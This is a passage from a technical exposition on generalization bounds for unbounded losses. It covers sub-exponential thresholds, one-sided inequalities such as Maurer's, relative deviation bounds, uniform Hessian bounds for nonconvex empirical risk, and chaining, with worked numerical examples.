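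The other 2.5% goes to the cover. The worst model in the ball has ν = 10 and b = 20. With a radius of 0.003, the deviation over the cover is 3.73, which is below the threshold of 5, and extending the bound to the whole class adds 0.31. The total, 4.0, is far above the smallest possible risk of 1. With n = 100,000 and a radius of 0.0003, the total falls to 0.46, compared with 0.09 for the capped loss. Most of the difference arises because ν is 10 for the worst uncapped model, while Hoeffding's inequality corresponds to ν = 2 for a loss between 0 and 4. The randomness of κ adds less than 0.01 at either sample size.

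Shapiro's 2008 slides contain a general version of this step in which κ needs only a finite MGF near zero. The sample size must then meet the larger of two requirements. The requirement for the cover contains d times a logarithm, and the requirement for κ is a constant times log(2/α), where α is the allowed failure probability. This theorem has no threshold because it assumes that the difference between any two models' losses is sub-Gaussian. If the differences are sub-exponential, the requirement for the cover must also include the sample-size condition.

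The bound on the average of κ has to hold with only moderate confidence, so κ can have heavier tails than the losses. If κ has finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality keeps its average within 0.2 standard deviations of its mean at n = 1,000 with probability at least 97.5%. Chebyshev's inequality would be too weak for the cover, because the deviation would grow like √N. *Concentration Inequalities for the Stochastic Optimization of Unbounded Objectives* (Birrell, 2025) instead replaces the fixed limits in a classical inequality with limits that depend on the sample, and uses the new inequality to derive a uniform law of large numbers for unbounded losses.

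### More parameters than examples

A cover of the unit ball at radius 0.01 has a log N of at least 4.6d, which is at least 4.6n when there are at least as many parameters as examples. The sample-size condition then requires b to be less than a third of ν. None of the unbounded losses considered so far satisfies this with the values of ν and b given for them. Even if one did, the square-root bound would allow a deviation of more than 3ν.

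The loss that is almost always 1 shows why the threshold matters. At d = n = 1,000, the valid bound is 5.3, and the largest gap among independent models would be about 2.9. The Gaussian square-root formula gives only 0.33 because ν is 0.1. This is about a third of the risk, so it would look like an informative guarantee for a model with as many parameters as examples, but the formula does not hold at this d and n.

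The condition is impractical for large networks. The 100-megabyte network counted earlier has a log N of about 554 million. If its losses were exponential with mean 1, the square-root bound would apply only with at least 2.2 billion examples, and with 2.2 billion the permitted error would still equal the risk. According to *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026), uniform bounds that use weight norms instead of covering numbers are also vacuous at practical scale.

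Some problems need a sample that grows linearly in d, so this growth does not come only from the covering argument. Shapiro takes the loss ‖w‖²ᵏ − 2k x·w on the unit ball, where k is a whole number and x is normal with mean zero and variance σ² in each direction. The risk is ‖w‖²ᵏ, and the best model is w = 0. For k = 1, the empirical risk minimiser is the sample average of x, as long as that average lies in the ball. For any k, n must exceed dσ²/ε^((2k−1)/k) for the empirical risk minimiser to have risk within ε of the best with probability above 70%. With k = 1, σ = 1, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000 examples. The exponent of 1/ε rises from 1 towards 2 as k grows.

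Some convex problems need fewer samples than the covering bound requires. Liu and Tong (2024), in *Metric Entropy-Free Sample Complexity Bounds for Sample Average Approximation*, prove sample-size bounds with no covering number for convex losses, with a small penalty on the distance from a starting point. Their results include losses whose κ is sub-exponential. They point out that constants such as the variance of the gradient may grow with d, and in Shapiro's example that variance is proportional to dσ². When these constants stay moderate, d can be larger than n.

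A separate objection applies even when the losses are bounded and there is no threshold. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, show that uniform convergence can fail even when it is required only over the models that training would select on typical samples. In their example, the inputs have a few coordinates that determine the label and D noise coordinates, with D much larger than n. One gradient step gives a linear classifier whose output, multiplied by the correct label, is about 4 ± 32√(n/D) on a fresh example. With D = 1,000n the second term is about 1, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training example this product is about 36, because the noise weights are the sum of the training noise. Flipping the sign of the noise in every training example gives an equally probable sample, but the product is then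 about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Any set of samples with probability at least 1 − δ (for δ up to 1/4) contains such a pair of samples, so the uniform bound is at least 1 − ε for a classifier whose true error is at most ε. This argument uses neither a cover nor a union bound, and a sharper tail inequality would not change it.

Nagarajan and Kolter also trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. It misclassified every point in a similarly altered sample, while its test error fell roughly like 1/√n. Uniform convergence is nevertheless necessary for learning that must succeed on every distribution. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) reconciles the two results by noting that uniform convergence is necessary for a whole classification or regression problem, whereas it failed here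 for one algorithm on one distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter state that their result would not apply to a bound that only limits how far the empirical risk can fall below the risk.

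## Does the threshold matter when the only worry is underestimating the risk?

An overfitted model has an empirical risk that is too low. The bounds so far control errors in both directions, but to guard against overfitting we only need R − R_n to be small. For a non-negative loss, this is the light tail of the distribution. One example can raise R_n above R by any amount, but it can lower R_n below R by at most R/n, because no loss is less than zero.

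The restriction |λ| ≤ 1/b matters only for the heavy upper tail. To bound the probability that R_n is too low, we use E exp(−λ · loss) with λ > 0. This expectation never exceeds 1 when the loss is nonnegative, so we can use any positive λ.

### Maurer's inequality

Write ℓ for the loss of a fixed model on one example. Maurer (2003), in *A Bound on the Deviation Probability for Sums of Non-Negative Random Variables*, proves that if ℓ is non-negative and Eℓ² is finite, then for every t > 0

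P( R − R_n ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −nt² / (2Eℓ²) )

The inequality has no scale parameter or threshold, and it does not require the loss to be sub-exponential. It holds at every t for the log-normal loss from an earlier section, which has Eℓ² ≈ 7.39.

The proof rests on the fact that exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0. Both sides equal 1 at x = 0, and the slope of the left side, −exp(−x), is never more than the slope of the right side, −1 + x. The inequality fails for negative x, which is why the loss must be non-negative. Setting x = λℓ and taking expectations gives

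E exp(−λℓ) ≤ 1 − λR + λ²Eℓ²/2 ≤ exp( −λR + λ²Eℓ²/2 )

where the last step uses 1 + z ≤ exp(z). Multiplying by exp(λR) gives E exp(λ(R − ℓ)) ≤ exp(λ²Eℓ²/2) for every λ ≥ 0. This is the sub-Gaussian condition for one sign of λ, and the Chernoff method with λ = t/Eℓ² finishes the proof.

If the examples have different distributions, the average of their second moments replaces Eℓ². In the earlier case of 999 exponential losses with mean 1 and one with mean 50, that average is about 7, so the empirical risk falls 0.5 below its expected value with probability at most exp(−17.9), or 2 × 10⁻⁸, whereas it rises 0.5 above it with probability at least 2 × 10⁻⁶.

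Maurer credits the short proof to a suggestion by Colin McDiarmid, but the inequality is older. Pinelis (2015), in *Optimal binomial, Poisson, and normal left-tail domination*, traces it to a 1989 paper he wrote with Sergey Utev and remarks that few people seem to have known of it.

### Empirical risk minimisation needs the heavy side only once

Applying the inequality to N models with confidence level δ/N each, we get, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all N models at once,

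R(w) ≤ R_n(w) + √( 2Eℓ_w² log(N/δ) / n )

where ℓ_w is the loss of model w. This holds for every N. To turn it into a guarantee for the empirical minimiser ŵ, recall that its risk exceeds that of a competitor v by at most

[R(ŵ) − R_n(ŵ)] + [R_n(v) − R(v)]

Because ŵ depends on the data, the first bracket needs a uniform bound, but only on the light side. The last bracket is on the heavy side, but v can be the best model in the class, which does not depend on the data. That bracket therefore needs a bound for only one model, with no union bound.

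For the exponential loss with mean 1, n = 1,000 and a failure probability of 0.025, the Bernstein form bounds the last bracket by 0.09, whatever N is. Chebyshev's inequality gives 0.20. It needs only a finite variance, but it is far weaker at high confidence. *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses* (2014) makes the general point that minimising ordinary averages cannot match the guarantees for bounded losses, because averages perform poorly when tails are heavy. For a finite class with finite second moments, that weakness affects this argument only through v.

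An infinite class adds one more heavy-side event, in which the average of the per-example constants κ(z) is far above its mean. The union bound over the cover does not include this event either.

In the regression example, a model with risk R has Eℓ² = 3R², which is at most 75 in the unit ball. With d = 10, n = 1,000, a cover at radius 0.003, and δ = 0.05 divided equally among the three events, the light-side term is 3.2, the step to the cover adds 0.3, and the comparison with w₀ adds 0.2. The risk of ŵ is then within 3.7 of the best possible, whereas the two-sided bound of the previous section gives about 8. With n = 100,000 and a radius of 0.0003, the two bounds fall to 0.42 and 0.92.

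The two sides differ greatly when d is large. With w₀ = 0 and d = 200n, some model in the unit ball has an empirical risk at least 228 above its risk, but none has an empirical risk more than 2 below its risk, because no risk in the ball exceeds 2. The heavy side of the gap depends on the largest eigenvalue of the sample matrix S, which has no upper limit. The light side depends on how far the eigenvalues fall below 1, which is at most 1 because they cannot be negative. This shortfall also appears in a PAC-Bayes bound for linear predictors with squared loss in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020).

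### The sample still supports no more models

Since R − R_n can never exceed R, a bound on it says something only if the permitted error is below R. For Maurer's inequality with a union bound, this requires

log(N/δ) < nR² / (2Eℓ²)

The right side is at most n/2, because Eℓ² is at least R². For the exponential loss it is n/4, which is 250 at n = 1,000. The threshold imposed the same limit, so the exponential-loss class of the previous section can again have at most 46 parameters. Beyond 46 parameters, Maurer's bound is true but vacuous, while the square-root bound is no longer proved and eventually becomes false.

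Part of the limit comes from using the second moment, which is the variance plus R². For the exponential loss, the second moment is 2 and the variance is 1. Maurer shows that when the losses are identically distributed, the one-sided version of Bernstein's inequality is always stronger than the second-moment bound. Here it gives the exponent −nt²/(2σ² + 2tR/3).

Pinelis finds the best possible result for non-negative losses with given values of R and Eℓ². The worst such loss equals Eℓ²/R with probability R²/Eℓ² and is otherwise zero. With the moments of the exponential loss, the worst loss is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The number of non-zero losses in the sample is then binomial, and the Chernoff method for the binomial distribution gives the fourth row of the table below, which shows the exponent per example.

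| Bound on P(R − R_n ≥ t) | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maurer | 0.0025 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| One-sided Bernstein | 0.0048 | 0.107 | 0.38 |
| Pinelis and Utev, Poisson form | 0.0026 | 0.077 | 0.50 |
| Pinelis, binomial form | 0.0050 | 0.131 | 0.69 |
| True rate for the exponential loss | 0.0054 | 0.193 | infinite |

At t = 0.1, the binomial form recovers the exponent of a normal variable with the true variance. At t = 1, its exponent is log 2, because all n losses are zero with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If N models had independent losses of this kind and N were much larger than 2ⁿ, some model would almost certainly have an empirical risk of zero and a true risk of 1. So at n = 1,000, an argument that uses only the first two moments cannot give an informative bound when log N is much larger than 693.

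The exponential loss is almost never close to zero on every example, so its exact rate gives a better bound. With 1,000 parameters and 1,000 examples, log(N/δ) is about 5,306, and the exact rate still guarantees that every model in the cover has an empirical risk of at least 0.0018. This guarantee is of little use, since the true risk is 1.

The second moment can be a poor guide to how far R_n can fall below R. The previous section's loss is exactly 1 on 99% of examples and larger on the rest, so Eℓ² is 1.015. For log(N/δ) = 1,004 and n = 20,000, Maurer's inequality therefore allows R − R_n to be as large as 0.32. But the risk is 1.005 and the loss is never below 1, so R − R_n never exceeds 0.005. The square-root formula failed for this loss only when R_n was larger than R. Subtracting the known minimum of 1 from the loss before applying the inequality reduces the second moment to 0.005 and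 leaves R − R_n unchanged.

With more parameters than examples, a one-sided bound over a cover at radius 0.01 is always vacuous, because log N is at least 4.6n. For a bound over all weights, a sharper inequality would not fix this. If d ≥ n and the weights are unbounded, least squares reaches zero empirical risk on practically every sample, although every model has a risk of at least 1. Any bound that holds for all weights must therefore allow an error as large as the fitted model's risk.

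### Losses with infinite variance

The quadratic term in Maurer's proof can be replaced by a lower power. For 1 < p ≤ 2 and u ≥ 0,

exp(−u) ≤ 1 − u + uᵖ/p

Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, use this to bound the light side when only the p-th moment is finite. For a fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

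R − R_n ≤ (Eℓᵖ)^(1/p) · ( p/(p − 1) · log(1/δ)/n )^((p−1)/p)

At p = 2 this is Maurer's bound. *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Aminian, 2026) gives the same inequality for averages and extends it to finite classes with a union bound, which replaces δ with δ/N.

Suppose the loss exceeds s with probability (1 + s)^(−1.8). Its risk is 1.25 and its variance is infinite, but its moment of order 1.5 is about 4.27. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound permits an underestimate of 0.55 for one model and 0.97 for a million. The permitted underestimate stays below the risk until log(N/δ) reaches about 36. By contrast, the probability of a large overestimate decays only like a power of n, since one extreme example is enough to cause it.

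Eshima and colleagues also bound the largest value of R − R_n over an infinite class. Replacing one example can raise this largest gap only by making that example's loss smaller, so the increase is at most the old loss divided by n. They therefore need only the p-th moment to control how far the largest gap rises above its expected value. They bound that expected value by twice the Rademacher complexity, which is the expected value of the largest average loss over the class when each loss is multiplied by a random sign.

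This last step brings the heavy tail back, because multiplying a loss by a random sign makes its two tails equally heavy. Eshima and colleagues note that a finite p-th moment does not ensure that the complexity is finite or shrinks with n. For the previous section's 201¹⁰⁰⁰ models with independent exponential losses and n = 1,000, the complexity is about 7.7, so the bound is above 15, even though the gap it bounds is never more than 1.

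A finite mean is not enough to control either overestimation or underestimation of the risk. Let the loss be 2n with probability 1/(2n) and otherwise zero, so that its risk is 1. However large n is, the empirical risk is at least 2 with probability about 0.39 and zero with probability about 0.61. According to *Sharp Tail Bounds Beyond Twice the Mean* (2026), this loss maximises the probability that n independent non-negative losses, each with mean at most 1, have an average of at least 2.

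Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, make the left side the assumption. They require a constant K with

E exp(γ(R − ℓ)) ≤ exp(γ²K) for all γ in a chosen interval from γ₁ to γ₂

They prove that a finite second moment suffices for a non-negative loss, even over all γ ≥ 0, with K equal to the larger of R² and the variance. Maurer's calculation gives half the sum of the two, which is never worse. If γ₁ is positive, a finite mean also suffices, with K = R/γ₁. But their bound on the error includes the term γK, which is then at least R, so the bound is vacuous. They estimate K from data, and a small K avoids this problem.

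### Relative deviation bounds

For a classifier with a loss of 1 for each error, Eℓ² equals R, so Maurer's inequality limits the underestimate of the risk to √(2R log(N/δ)/n). Bounds that shrink with the risk in this way are called relative deviation bounds. If a classifier fixed in advance makes no errors on 1,000 examples, its error rate is at most 2 log(20)/1,000, or 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Bernstein's inequality gave 0.8%, and the exact bound is 0.3%.

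The regression loss has Eℓ² = 3R², so there the permitted error is proportional to R itself:

R(w) ≤ R_n(w) / ( 1 − √(6 log(N/δ)/n) ) if log(N/δ) < n/6

For the cover with d = 10 and n = 1,000, every member's risk is at most 2.8 times its empirical risk.

Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, extend such bounds to infinite classes and unbounded losses with a finite moment of order α > 1. For any level s, the question "is the loss above s?" defines a classifier. The risk is the integral over s of the probability that the loss exceeds s, and the empirical risk is the integral of the corresponding fraction of the sample. They apply a relative deviation bound to all these classifiers at once and integrate the result. For α > 2, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

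R ≤ R_n + 2Λ (Eℓ^α)^(1/α) √(D/n), where D = d log(2en/d) + log(4/δ)

Λ depends only on α, e is the base of the natural logarithm, and d is the pseudo-dimension, the largest number of examples the class can split in every possible way using such levels. At α = 2 the bound gains a logarithmic factor, and for α < 2 the permitted error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. This approach needs neither a cover nor a limit on how fast the loss changes with w, but its constants are larger. With exponential losses and α = 3, Λ is 1.31 and the permitted error is about 4.8√(D/n). At n = 1,000 the permitted error is below the risk only if the pseudo-dimension is 5 or less.

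The paper also proves a bound in the other direction, which at first sight contradicts the existence of a threshold:

R_n ≤ R + 2Λ (average of ℓ^α over the sample)^(1/α) √(D/n)

The inequality here uses the sample's third moment. If one of 1,000 losses equals 1,000, it raises the empirical risk by 1, but it also raises the cube root of that moment to at least 100. With D = 40, the permitted error is then at least 52. The inequality still holds with the large loss because its right side grows too, so it does not guarantee in advance that R_n − R will be small.

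Vladimir Vapnik published one-sided versions of these results in 1998. Cortes and colleagues consider his proofs for unbounded losses incorrect or incomplete. They also found that earlier proofs for classifiers relied on an unproved claim that a binomial variable with n trials is at least its mean with probability above 1/4 when the success probability exceeds 1/n. Greenberg and Mohri have since proved the claim.

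### Quantities that need both sides

Maurer's inequality doesn't apply to a quantity that can be very negative as well as very positive. One example is the gradient of the squared loss, −2(y − w·x)x, because each coordinate is a product of two normal variables and has exponential tails in both directions. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is 2xxᵀ. A lower bound on the curvature of the empirical risk depends only on the Hessian's light lower tail, but an upper bound depends on its heavy upper tail, and many proofs need both bounds.

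Differences of losses are the most costly case, because they are what one would like to use. For a model w at distance r from w₀, the excess loss over w₀ is

(u·x)² − 2 · noise · (u·x), where u = w − w₀

Its variance is 4r² + 2r⁴. At r = 0.1 this is 0.04, while the second moment of the loss itself is 3.06, so working with differences could reduce the permitted error by a factor of almost nine. But the product term can be very large with either sign. Averaging over the noise and then over x, we find

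E exp(−λ · excess loss) = ( 1 − 2(2λ² − λ)r² )^(−1/2)

which is infinite once λ reaches (1 + √(1 + 4/r²))/4. The limit is 5.3 at r = 0.1 and 0.81 at r = 1. A union bound over excess losses therefore has a threshold even when the only worry is underestimating them.

The square (u·x)² is still non-negative, which suggests treating the two terms separately. *Learning without Concentration* (2014) studies empirical risk minimisation with squared loss over a convex class, without assuming bounded or light-tailed variables. It instead assumes a small-ball condition, meaning that |u·x| is at least some fixed fraction of its typical size with at least some fixed probability. In the regression example, |u·x| is at least r/2 with probability 0.617, so we expect 617 of 1,000 examples to reach r/2. By Maurer's inequality, applied to the 0-or-1 variable that records whether an example reaches r/2, the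 probability that fewer than half that many do is at most exp(−77). Otherwise the average of (u·x)² is at least 0.077r², compared with an expected value of r².

Applying Maurer's inequality directly to (u·x)² gives a smaller failure probability, exp(−142), but requires a finite fourth moment of u·x. The small-ball argument doesn't require this, but it loses a constant factor. *Extending the small-ball method* (Mendelson, 2017) brings that factor close to 1 and drops the small-ball condition. Neither argument helps with the product term, which still needs a bound in both directions.

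## How does a proof over all parameter values of a model stay below the threshold?

A uniform bound on the gap between R_n and R guarantees that the empirical minimiser has low risk, but it doesn't help to find that minimiser. When the loss is not convex in w, gradient descent can stop at any local minimum of R_n, and R_n can have local minima that R lacks even when the two are close. For example, adding 0.01 sin(1000w₁) to a risk changes its value by at most 0.01, but its slope by up to 10 and its second derivative by up to 10,000. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2018) warn in *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk* that sampling can create many spurious local minima in this way.

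*The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Nonconvex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2018) proves that the gradient and Hessian of R_n are close to those of R at every w in a ball, once n exceeds a multiple of d log d. The proof for the Hessian is a covering argument for a sub-exponential quantity.

### Three assumptions

Let w range over a ball of radius r in d dimensions, and write ℓ(w; z) for the loss of model w on example z. The norm of a symmetric matrix M is the largest value of |u·Mu| over unit vectors u. The theorem assumes:

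- Sub-Gaussian gradient: E exp(a·(∇ℓ − E∇ℓ)) ≤ exp(τ²‖a‖²/2) for every w in the ball and every vector a.
- Sub-exponential Hessian: for every w in the ball and every unit vector u, the curvature u·∇²ℓ(w; z)u minus its mean has ψ₁ norm at most τ².
- Lipschitz Hessian: ‖∇²ℓ(w; z) − ∇²ℓ(v; z)‖ ≤ J(z)‖w − v‖, where J(z) has mean at most J*. Here J* may be as large as τ³dᶜ for some fixed power c, and ‖∇²R‖ must be at most τ²dᶜ at one point of the ball.

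Let C be a universal constant times the largest of c, log(rτ/δ) and 1. If n ≥ Cd log d, then each of the following holds for all w in the ball with probability at least 1 − δ:

‖∇R_n(w) − ∇R(w)‖ ≤ τ √( Cd log n / n )

‖∇²R_n(w) − ∇²R(w)‖ ≤ τ² √( Cd log n / n )

Binary linear classification shows why the Hessian has heavier tails than the gradient. The label y is 1 with probability σ(w₀·x) and 0 otherwise, where σ is the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), and the loss is (y − σ(w·x))². Each derivative with respect to w adds a factor of x, so the gradient is αx and the Hessian is βxxᵀ, where α and β depend on y and w·x. For the logistic function, |α| is at most 0.30 and β lies between −0.12 and 0.154.

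Along a unit direction u, the gradient is α(u·x), which is sub-Gaussian if the features are. The Hessian is β(u·x)², which is sub-exponential because it contains the square of a sub-Gaussian variable. β can have either sign, so both tails can be heavy, and the one-sided inequalities of the previous section do not apply.

The third derivative adds a third factor of ‖x‖, so J(z) = 0.202‖x‖³. For normal features, J(z) is sub-Weibull of order 2/3, and its MGF is infinite for every λ > 0. The third assumption can still hold because it requires only a finite mean.

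Squared error in linear regression fails the first assumption because its gradient has exponential tails. Robust regression, which replaces the square with a function of bounded slope, satisfies it.

### The Hessian proof

The appendix of the 2016 version, *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, proves the Hessian bound using a cover of parameters and a cover of directions. The paper does not track constants, so the constants below come from the conversions derived earlier.

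Fix one model w and one unit vector u. A ψ₁ norm of τ² gives ν² = 2τ⁴ and b = τ², so the threshold is 2τ². For every t up to 2τ²,

P( |u·(∇²R_n(w) − ∇²R(w))u| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −nt² / (4τ⁴) )

The norm involves every direction u, so the next step is to cover the unit sphere at radius 1/4. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* shows that the sphere has the same bound on its covering number as the ball, which here is 9ᵈ. Let u be a direction that attains the norm of M, and let q be a member of the cover within 1/4 of it. Then

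|u·Mu − q·Mq| = |u·M(u − q) + (u − q)·Mq| ≤ ‖M‖/2

so |q·Mq| is at least half of ‖M‖, and the norm is at most twice the largest value over the cover. The cost of moving from the cover to the whole sphere is this factor of 2, whatever the data. The radius therefore doesn't have to shrink as n grows.

A cover of the parameter ball at radius ε has at most (1 + 2r/ε)ᵈ members. Together the two covers give

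N = 9ᵈ (1 + 2r/ε)ᵈ

pairs of a model and a direction. Assigning half of δ to the union bound over these pairs, we find that the error in curvature at every pair is at most

s = 2τ² √( log(4N/δ) / n )

provided that s is at most 2τ². The norm of the Hessian error is then at most 2s at every model in the cover.

Extending the bound to the whole ball works as it did for the loss, with J in place of the per-example constant κ, and adds at most ε times the sum of J* and the sample average of J. By Markov's inequality, the average of J exceeds 2J*/δ with probability at most δ/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every w in the ball,

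‖∇²R_n(w) − ∇²R(w)‖ ≤ 4τ² √( log(4N/δ) / n ) + εJ*(1 + 2/δ)

Markov's inequality is crude, and the last term is large unless ε is small. Setting ε = δτ²/(3J*n) reduces it to at most τ²/n, and log N becomes

d log( 9 + 54rJ*n/(δτ²) )

When J* is at most τ³dᶜ, this is of order d(log n + c log d + log(rτ/δ)), which explains the form of the constant C. Mei and colleagues remark that the required sample size depends only logarithmically on J*, so they can let J* grow like a power of d.

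The Lipschitz assumption cannot simply be dropped, though. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) studies a nonsmooth loss for which sampling creates sharp local minima near a saddle point of the risk. According to the paper, a slightly smoothed version of that loss has a benign empirical landscape.

### Where the sample-size condition enters

The square-root formula requires s ≤ 2τ², which is the same as

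n ≥ log(4N/δ)

Since log N is of order d log n, a large enough multiple of d log d examples satisfies this. At the smallest such n, the bound on the Hessian error is 4τ² plus the remainder, and it shrinks as n grows. So n ≥ Cd log d keeps the deviation at order τ² or below, inside the Gaussian regime.

With fewer examples, the exponential regime applies and the first term of the bound becomes 4τ² log(4N/δ)/n. The gradient has no such threshold because it is sub-Gaussian.

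The condition is mild for the classifier, for example with d = 10 standard normal features, ‖w₀‖ = 1, r = 3 and δ = 0.05. The square of a standard normal variable has ψ₁ norm 8/3. Multiplying this norm by the largest |β| and doubling for centring gives τ² = 0.82, while J* is about 6.9. A radius of 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ keeps the remainder at 0.01, and log(4N/δ) is then 147.

The Gaussian regime therefore begins at 147 examples, where the bound is about 3.3. But no curvature of R exceeds 0.154, and the smallest curvature at w₀ is 0.047. To guarantee that R_n curves upwards at w₀, we need a bound below 0.047, and reducing it to 0.04 takes about 1.8 million examples.

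Most of this number comes from using the ψ₁ norm. The curvature β(u·x)² satisfies Bernstein's moment condition with v = 0.071 and c = 0.31, whereas the norm gave ν² = 1.35. With these constants, the Bernstein form needs about 99,000 examples, and its linear term contributes only 3% of the deviation. Determining the sign of the curvature thus takes hundreds of times as many examples as reaching the Gaussian regime. Even 99,000 is probably very pessimistic, because Mei and colleagues plot a single sample with d = 2 and n = 40 in which the empirical risk already has the same general shape as the risk.

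### One minimum in binary classification

A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero. Mei and colleagues transfer the stationary points of R to R_n when R satisfies two conditions for some γ and η: its gradient is longer than γ on the boundary of the ball, and wherever the gradient is no longer than γ, every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least η in absolute value. If

n ≥ 4Cd log n · max( τ²/γ², τ⁴/η² )

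then with probability at least 1 − δ the stationary points of R and R_n correspond one to one, with minima matching minima and saddles matching saddles. At this sample size the error is at most γ/2 for the gradient and η/2 for the Hessian, so neither can change the classification of a point.

When γ > 2τ and η > 2τ², the printed condition can be weaker than n ≥ Cd log d. The result relies on the uniform bounds above, so in that case it also needs their requirement. Without it, the Hessian error could be in the exponential regime.

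For the classifier we can find the stationary points of R directly. Averaging over the labels gives

(w − w₀)·∇R(w) = 2E[ (σ(w·x) − σ(w₀·x)) σ′(w·x) (w − w₀)·x ]

Since σ is increasing, the first and last factors always have the same sign, and σ′ is positive. The expectation is therefore positive unless (w − w₀)·x is always zero, which the paper excludes by assuming that the features vary in every direction. So w₀ is the only stationary point of R. The Hessian there is 2E[σ′(w₀·x)² xxᵀ], and its eigenvalues are all positive.

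Away from w₀, the gradient of R is bounded away from zero, so a small enough uniform bound on the gradient error ensures that R_n has no stationary point there. Near w₀, the Hessian of R is positive, so a small enough uniform bound on the Hessian error makes R_n strictly convex there, with at most one stationary point.

The full theorem assumes ‖w₀‖ ≤ r/3 and n ≥ C₁d log d. With probability at least 1 − δ, R_n then has a single local minimum in the ball, which is also the global minimum and lies within C₂√(d log n / n) of w₀. Gradient descent with a small fixed step converges to this minimum from any starting point within 2r/3 of w₀. Each step shrinks the distance to the minimum by a constant factor that does not depend on d or n. The required sample size is optimal up to logarithmic factors, because no method can estimate w₀ from fewer than d binary labels.

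The logarithm is an artifact of the proof, at least for normal features. Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, estimate the expected number of local minima without using a cover. They use the Kac–Rice formula, which gives the expected number of points where a random function has zero gradient. As n and d grow together, a constant ratio n/d is typically enough to keep the expected number of local minima from growing exponentially and to ensure that all the minima have the same limiting estimation error.

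Their conclusion is weaker than uniqueness, although they expect the minimum to be unique in these cases. In simulations of robust regression with d = 200, they ran gradient descent from 30 random starting points on each of 30 data sets. Above a certain value of n/d, the runs on a data set ended at the same minimum, and below it the runs ended at very different points.

### More parameters than examples

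The size of the cover determines the sample-size condition, so a smaller cover can allow d to exceed n. Suppose that only s₀ of the d weights in w₀ are non-zero, and consider the curvature of R_n only at models and along directions with at most s₀ non-zero entries. If n ≥ C s₀ log(nd), then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all such models and directions at once,

|u·(∇²R_n(w) − ∇²R(w))u| ≤ τ² √( C s₀ log(nd) / n )

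The cover now consists of many low-dimensional covers. We choose which s₀ coordinates of w are non-zero and which s₀ coordinates of u are, and for each choice we cover an s₀-dimensional ball and an s₀-dimensional sphere. The number of parameters affects log N through the number of ways to choose the coordinates and through J*, and each adds only a multiple of s₀ log d.

Suppose the same classifier has 10 million features, of which 5 have non-zero weights. J* is now about 6 billion, so the radius has to be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ to keep the remainder at 0.01. Choosing the coordinates adds 152 to log N and the covers add 174, so log(4N/δ) is 330. The Gaussian regime therefore begins at 330 examples, compared with about 349 million for a cover of the full ball at the same radius. With the Bernstein constants, 222,000 examples keep the error in curvature at 0.04 along every sparse direction, even though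 the model has 45 times as many parameters as examples.

This result covers only sparse models, but gradient descent can visit others. Mei and colleagues therefore minimise R_n(w) + λ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. They also prove a bound that holds for every w in the ball:

|(∇R_n(w) − ∇R(w))·(w − w₀)| ≤ (T + Lτ) √( C₁ log(nd) / n ) ‖w − w₀‖₁

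T limits the size of every coordinate of the loss gradient. The bound also assumes that (w − w₀)·∇ℓ depends on w only through a single linear function of w − w₀, and L limits how fast this product changes with that function. Because the right side measures distance by ‖w − w₀‖₁, the proof needs to control only the largest coordinate of the gradient's error, not its full length, so d appears only in a logarithm. The bound has no threshold and requires no minimum n.

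For the classifier, the theorem needs stronger assumptions, including bounded features. With n ≥ Cs₀ log d and a penalty of order √(log d / n), every stationary point of the penalised risk lies within a constant times √(s₀ log d / n) of w₀. For the minimum to be unique, the sample size must be larger by a further factor of log d. Normal features are unbounded, and truncating them adds a factor of log(nd) to the error bound. Even when the minimum is unique, the theorem does not provide a fast algorithm for finding it.

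## Do covers at many scales, or bounds on the largest deviation, remove the threshold?

Most of the covers so far had one radius, and the union bound over them did not account for how similar neighbouring models are. Chaining, which Andrey Kolmogorov and Richard Dudley helped develop, uses covers of many radii and applies the union bound only to differences between neighbours.

### One union bound per scale

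Write G(w) = R_n(w) − R(w) for the gap at w, and let the distance D between two models be the ψ₁ norm of the centred difference between their losses. That difference is sub-exponential with ν² = 2D² and b = D. For N pairs of models, each at distance at most D, the Bernstein form gives

E( largest difference in G ) ≤ 2D √(log N / n) + D log N / n

Now take covers with radii ε₀, ε₀/2, ε₀/4 and so on. The coarsest is a single model v₀ that lies within ε₀ of every other model. Link each member of a cover to the nearest member of the next coarser one. Every model in the kth cover then has a chain of k links back to v₀, and its gap is G(v₀) plus the differences along the chain. If εₖ is the radius of the kth cover and Nₖ its size, at most Nₖ links lead into it, each of length at most 2εₖ. Since G(v₀) has mean zero,

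E( largest gap ) ≤ Σ ( 4εₖ √(log Nₖ / n) + 2εₖ log Nₖ / n )

The covering number N(ε) is at least Nₖ for every radius between εₖ/2 and εₖ, so we can replace each term by twice an integral over that range:

E( largest gap ) ≤ (8/√n) ∫ √log N(ε) dε + (4/n) ∫ log N(ε) dε

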